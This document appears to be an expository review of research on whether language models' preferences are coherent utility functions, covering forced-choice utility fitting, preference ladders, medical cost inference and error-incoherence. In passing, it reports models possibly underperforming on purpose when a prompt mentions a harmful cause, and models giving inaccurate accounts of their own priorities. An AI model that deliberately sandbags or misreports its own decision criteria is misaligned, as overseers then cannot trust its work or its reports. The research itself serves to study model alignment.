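If losses make some agents more coherent, they might also make them more goal-directed, which is what worries people about advanced AI. Shah objected that any behaviour maximises some utility function, so coherence doesn't favour goal-directed behaviour. Grace replied that coherence can make some behaviour more likely without ruling any out.

Her reply depends on what is going on inside the agent. Two couples might be sitting in parked cars, one because they are happy there and the other because they can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settles the argument. Likewise, an observer can always invent a utility function that fits the gym assistant's purchases. But if the assistant actually wants its user to have both the membership and the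 money, its preferences still conflict, and it has a reason to change them.

Grace expects such changes to be small. An agent that values a red ball at anywhere between ten and fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting one exact sequence of trades. It would then get more of what it already wanted, much as a company does better under one chief executive than under three who keep reversing each other's decisions. Grace thinks the pressure pushes systems towards having goals, but she doesn't claim to know how strong it is. People still make the inconsistent choices in Allais's experiment after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. Even when a system has no preferences of its own, its makers have a reason to change it if its behaviour gets in the way of what they want.

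Grace also doubts that an incoherent agent has more reason to become coherent than to become less coherent. Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It will swap $2 for an apple, then the apple for $1. An observer would say it has lost a dollar, but by its own preferences it has lost nothing, because $1 is as good as an apple and an apple is as good as $2. If it also thinks a loaf of bread is worth $2, the loaf is worth both one apple and two apples, and the confusion spreads to everything it compares with money. Such an agent could equally judge that becoming more coherent or less coherent would be an improvement.

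In reinforcement learning, losing the dollar lowers the reward whatever the agent's preferences imply. An agent that revises its own preferences has no such outside standard, so it would have to treat some of them as more important than others, for example by caring more about its final balance than about any single trade. People seem to do something like this when they notice a conflict, and Grace thinks they usually become more coherent as a result. A language model might do the same if it had learned from people how to respond to a loss, but the habit would come from its training, not from the logic of the money pump.

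## Whether models' preferences are becoming more like a utility function

If more capable models are turning into expected-utility maximisers, their preferences should contain fewer cycles, and a single set of utilities should predict both their choices between guaranteed outcomes and their choices between gambles. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reported both trends. Other researchers have since disputed how much the trends mean.

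### Choices among 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and a devastating asteroid strike. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and required the answer "A" or "B". They repeated most questions ten times and presented each pair in both orders.

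Models sometimes give different answers to the same question, so Mazeika and colleagues used a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The chance of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose a kayak has a mean utility of 1 and a horse has a mean of 0, both with a variance of 0.5. The formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose the kayak 84% of the time. If the kayak's mean were 2, it should do so 98% of the time.

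The Thurstonian model uses only 1,000 numbers to describe preferences across all 124,750 pairs of the 500 outcomes, so it would predict badly if those preferences had no consistent order. Its predictions for pairs it wasn't fitted to became more accurate as the language models got larger. Preference cycles also became rarer, and for the largest models fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed one. Random choices would produce a cycle in 25% of triples, because two of the eight possible sets of answers to three pairwise questions are cycles.

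A model could rank outcomes consistently without following expected utility, as people who make Allais's choices may do. Mazeika and colleagues therefore added lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. If $100 has a utility of 2 and nothing has a utility of 0, the lottery should have a utility of 1. They also used events whose probabilities the model had to estimate. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election should be the average of the utilities of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by their chances. For both kinds of lottery, the gap between the lottery's utility and this weighted average was smaller in more capable models. The fitting method doesn't guarantee this result, because it derives utilities from how reliably a model chooses one outcome over another.

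The last test used open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. That is far better than guessing among many paintings, but the utilities still failed to predict nearly 40% of the choices.

### What a forced choice leaves out

A model that has to answer "A" or "B" has no way to indicate indifference. This matters most for the best-known result in *Utility Engineering*, that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) used a rating scale to repeat the comparison between countries. GPT-4o consistently valued lives equally across nationalities when the scale had a neutral midpoint, but the unequal pattern returned without one. A slight leaning that appears only under a forced choice may still be a preference,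 but it is weak evidence that a model would sacrifice ten people for one.

The order of the options can also change a model's choice. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option was listed first, so it chose the money in one conversation and the car in another. Mazeika and colleagues average the results from the two orders, which turns this contradiction into a 50–50 split. They argue that the split reflects indifference, which the model expresses by always choosing "A". In support, they show that GPT-4o chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000 and the car in both orders when it was $1,000. Averaging also made the fitted utilities much better at predicting other choices.

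A bias towards the first letter could also explain the better predictions. The bias would decide the answer whenever the model's preference is weak, and averaging would cancel it.

The car example also doesn't show whether GPT-4o is indifferent or has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, a lack of preference that might remain even if the sum rose to $3,500. Mazeika and colleagues take larger models' greater decisiveness as a sign that their preferences are becoming complete. But an agent with many gaps would still give an answer for every pair if forced to choose, so researchers would need to raise the sum in small steps to tell a gap from indifference.

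A more general objection is that utility functions are easy to fit. Anyone can turn a consistent ranking of 500 outcomes into a utility function by numbering the outcomes from 1 to 500. The numbers might predict the model's choices among those outcomes without revealing any values that would also guide its choices among new ones.

Tests with other kinds of questions have given weaker results. In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, Seror (2025) asked 39 models five moral questions, such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings. Each model answered 161 times, each time choosing from a different menu of 100 combinations of answers. The menus worked like the budgets in Afriat's theorem, so Seror could check whether one stable set of moral preferences explained all the choices. Only seven models were more consistent than 95% of simulated random choosers,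 and about two would have passed by chance. One of the seven was the tiny Llama 3.2 1B. The test may be too strict, because a menu could leave out the answer that a consistent model would have chosen.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models for numerical judgments about what a person wants, such as how much that person would pay for something. In examples with flights, apartments and hotels, they found large, persistent inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce. The preferences were a user's, not the models' own, but models may still find it easier to rank outcomes than to assign consistent amounts to them.

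### Seven grades of the same outcome

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether models' preferences extend sensibly to new outcomes. They took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, making a seven-step ladder with the original in the middle. In the ladder for "A human is happy for ten minutes", the lowest step is a faint flicker of contentment and the highest is happiness more intense than anything the person has felt before.

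Another model, GPT-5.5, checked the ladders, and Ajayi and colleagues discarded 46 of the original 146. They then compared each step with 30 fixed alternatives, such as saving one alligator from death. A model made each comparison 20 times, half in each order. The seven steps of one ladder and one alternative give a curve:

p₁, p₂, …, p₇,

where p₁ is the share of trials in which the model chose the lowest step over the alternative, and p₇ is the share for the highest. A better outcome should never be chosen less often, so each number should be at least as large as the one before. Ajayi and colleagues call a curve strictly monotonic if it never dips. (A flat stretch is allowed.)

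Models correctly ordered two steps from the same ladder 97.3% of the time when they saw them side by side. But only 59.5% of the curves never dipped. In one example from MINT Lab's *Incoherent Values?*, a slide presentation of the study, GLM-4.5 twice became less likely to choose the person's happiness over the alligator as the happiness grew more intense.

| Model | Curves that never dip, without reasoning | Curves that never dip, with reasoning |
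|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | Not available |
| GLM-4.5 before post-training | 10.1% | Not available |

Reasoning raised the scores of the three GPT-5.4 models by 17 to 33 points but lowered GLM-4.5's. Size had no consistent effect. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than both the smaller and larger GPT-5.4 models, with and without reasoning, and the small Llama model scored slightly higher than the full GPT-5.4 did with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, may make the small model more coherent, but they did not test this.

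The two studies may not conflict as much as they seem to. Most random triples from a list of 500 contain outcomes that are far apart in value, such as an asteroid strike, a kayak and an end to poverty, which are easy to rank. The ladders require finer judgments. The earlier study also included models with as few as half a billion parameters, so the trend it found may reflect how incoherent very small models are, and may level off well before GPT-5.4.

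### Whether every dip is a contradiction

A curve fails the test if it dips once, however slightly. With 20 trials per step, one changed answer moves a point on the curve by 5 percentage points, which can be enough to make the curve fail. For example, the curve 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 45%, 75%, 90% fails only because it drops from 50% to 45%.

Ajayi and colleagues describe a dip as a preference cycle, but a dip doesn't always produce a cycle. Suppose a model chooses great happiness over the alligator in 60% of trials, and even greater happiness over the alligator in only 40%. It usually prefers the lesser happiness to the alligator, the alligator to the greater happiness, and the greater happiness to the lesser, which is a cycle. If the figures are instead 95% and 90%, the model usually prefers both kinds of happiness to the alligator, so its usual choices don't form a cycle.

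A model that fits the Thurstonian formula exactly can also produce a small dip. Suppose the alligator has a mean utility of 0 and a variance of 0.5. If one step has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5, the model chooses it over the alligator 84% of the time. If the next step has a higher mean of 1.2, but a variance of 1.5 because the model is less settled about it, the model chooses it over the alligator 80% of the time.

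The test is also lenient because a model that always chooses the alligator, at all seven steps, has a flat curve and passes. This seems to have helped Opus 4.6, whose average curve was quite flat. With reasoning, 80.1% of its curves never dipped, but only 58.0% had a statistically clear upward trend, so at least 22% passed without one. Reasoning also reduced the share of curves with a clear upward trend in all three GPT-5.4 models, by between 9 and 12 points. Some of the improvement from reasoning may therefore come from firmer choices that stay the same at every step, which are consistent but make the test easier to pass.

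Ajayi and colleagues made the test strict on purpose, and their defence of it is reasonable. The best-fitting curve without a dip explained 93% of the variation on average, and the relationship between the steps and a model's choices predicted its choices in new comparisons. The models were clearly responding to how good each outcome was, yet they failed to keep the steps in order. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be unable to tell some neighbouring steps apart. But neighbours make up 6 of the 21 pairs in a ladder, so even if every mistake in the side-by-side comparisons involved neighbours, models would still have ordered about 90% of neighbouring pairs correctly.

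The dips are therefore good evidence that the strength of a model's preference depends on the comparison, but weaker evidence of cycles. A more direct measure of cycles would count how often a model chooses a lower step over the alternative in most trials but chooses a higher step over it in fewer than half.

### Before and after post-training

The largest difference in the study is between GLM-4.5 before post-training (10.1%) and after it (70.7% to 79.5%). MINT Lab takes this as strong support for the view that a base model is a mixture of many personas and that post-training selects among them. A mixture would probably contradict itself, since different personas might answer at different steps.

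But the two versions were scored differently. The post-trained model answered each question 20 times, at a setting that makes its answers nearly repeatable, so many of its scores were probably exactly 0%, 50% or 100%. Equal scores count as a pass. Ajayi and colleagues scored the base model from the probabilities it gave to the possible answers. These probabilities are hardly ever equal, and a fall from 51.3% to 51.2% would be enough to fail a curve.

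The base model's curves show signs of order. The best-fitting curve that only rises or only falls explained 96% of their variation, one of the highest figures in the study. According to the supplementary material, the curves had a strong trend in the wrong direction, but the main results report a significant upward trend in 87.4% of them. These statements are hard to reconcile. If most curves fell, the base model may have misunderstood the question, and if most rose, it may have failed because of tiny dips. Ajayi and colleagues also had no side-by-side results for the base model, so it is unclear whether the model could order the steps at all.

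Scoring the post-trained GLM-4.5 from its probabilities as well would make the comparison fair. Until then, the result fits the idea that post-training makes preferences more coherent, but 60 or 70 points is probably not a reliable estimate of how much. (Without the base model, the average score for all the others rises from 59.5% to 62.8%.)

### The costs behind medical decisions

Smolin and Wilder specified in their prompts how the model should weigh one mistake against another, but Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, left that to the model. They reused the diagnosis tasks and models from their earlier work on beliefs and actions, and again took the probability p that a patient was ill from one conversation and the decision from another.

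They then looked for the costs that best explained the decisions. The expected cost of each action is

- diagnosing: (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm
- ruling out: p × cost of a missed case
- deferring: a fixed cost.

Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a missed case costs 4 and deferring costs 0.5. At p = 10%, ruling the illness out is cheapest, at 0.4. At 30%, diagnosing costs 0.7 and ruling out costs 1.2, so the model should defer. At 60%, diagnosing costs 0.4 and is the best choice. To allow for some randomness, Yamin and colleagues assumed that

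P(action) = exp(−expected cost of the action) / Σ exp(−expected cost of each action),

and chose the costs that made the observed decisions most probable. They also asked each model what costs it would use. The table shows how often each set of costs gave the decision that the model actually made.

| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs when the prompt included the model's own estimate of p |
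|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |

The models described their own priorities poorly, usually exaggerating how much worse a missed case was than a false alarm. The fitted costs did much better. In some tasks, however, the models deferred almost every time, which any low cost of deferring would explain. A good match on those tasks is therefore weak evidence that the model weighs one mistake against another.

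GPT-5's preferences were fairly coherent under each prompt, but they differed between prompts. In the last column, its decisions matched a single set of costs in every case, which looks like strong evidence of utility maximisation. But Yamin and colleagues had to estimate the costs again for the new prompt, and they changed substantially. When the prompt included the model's own probability, it deferred less, as if the cost of deferring had risen. An agent with fixed preferences would have no reason to change its priorities on seeing its own estimate.

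Telling the models which costs to use only partly worked. The fitted costs usually moved towards the ones in the instructions, but they often fell short or went too far. Sometimes they moved the wrong way, as they did in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning, the most accurate of the four.

### Whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer

An expected-utility maximiser ranks outcomes when asked and also acts to bring about the ones it ranks highly. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether seven newer models do this. They first repeated the forced-choice method with outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies, and the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of new choices on average.

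The models then wrote entries for a pretend competition, with tasks such as essays and translations. In the prompt, a sponsor promised to fund an outcome if the entry won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. A panel of other language models compared the two entries without being told which was which. The entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% interval from 48.7% to 53.6%, so whether the model preferred the promised outcome made no detectable difference.

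The models could have done better work, because entries written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of the time. What the sponsor would fund also affected their work somewhat. When the money would go to a harmful cause, the entry beat one written with no cause only 40.5% of the time. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, and post-training may have taught them to do worse work whenever a prompt mentioned something harmful. Either way, a coherent ranking of outcomes did not become a goal the models pursued in their writing. Shah's doubts about inferring goal-directed behaviour from coherence concerned arguments about ideal agents, but this experiment gives an example in real models.

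### Errors that vary from one attempt to the next

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether advanced AI is more likely to fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. Error-incoherence is the variance's share of the total:

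error-incoherence = sum of variance over all questions / sum of error over all questions.

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a squared bias of 4 and no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0%. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half is right on average and has a variance of 4, so its error-incoherence is 100%. If a model answers 10 and 14 equally often, its squared bias and variance are both 4, so its error-incoherence is 50%.

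Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 attempts per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on most of their tests, which included science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. When they split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half, error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half, although accuracy was similar. So the rise doesn't seem to be only because hard questions need more reasoning.

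The effect of size was mixed. On a general knowledge exam, larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions and slightly higher on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Small networks trained to imitate an optimisation procedure also became more error-incoherent as they grew, because their bias fell faster than their variance. Error-incoherence can rise even when a model becomes more reliable. If its squared bias falls from 6 to 1 and its variance from 4 to 2, its error-incoherence rises from 40% to 67%.

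Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a stable wrong goal. They add that bias could still dominate if developers train a capable model on the wrong objective. Their tasks had known right answers, so the results don't measure what goals a model has.

The word "incoherence" can also mislead, because this measure does not measure contradiction. A model that always answers both that 91 is prime and that 91 has a divisor other than 1 and itself contradicts itself every time, but its error-incoherence is 0 because its only mistake never varies.

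The same is true of preferences. Suppose the right choices are A over B, B over C and A over C, and each right choice scores 1 and each wrong one 0.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | A every time | A every time |
| B or C | B every time | B every time |
| A or C | C every time | A in 80% of attempts |
| Attempts that form a cycle | 100% | 20% |
| Squared bias | 1 | 0.04 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.16 |
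| Error-incoherence | 0% | 80% |

The older model's usual preferences form a perfect cycle. The newer model's are transitive, and it makes fewer mistakes, yet its error-incoherence is 80%, up from 0% in the older model. So the decline in cycles that Mazeika and colleagues found is compatible with a rise in error-incoherence.

The findings about reasoning are also compatible. Ajayi and colleagues compared models with reasoning switched on and off, while *The Hot Mess of AI* compared longer and shorter attempts by models that were already reasoning. Hägele and colleagues came closer to the on-off comparison when they allowed models to reason for longer, and error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several attempts reduced it more reliably, because the average of ten independent attempts has a tenth of the variance of a single attempt. Averaging would not help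 the older model in the table, because it would choose C over A all ten times.
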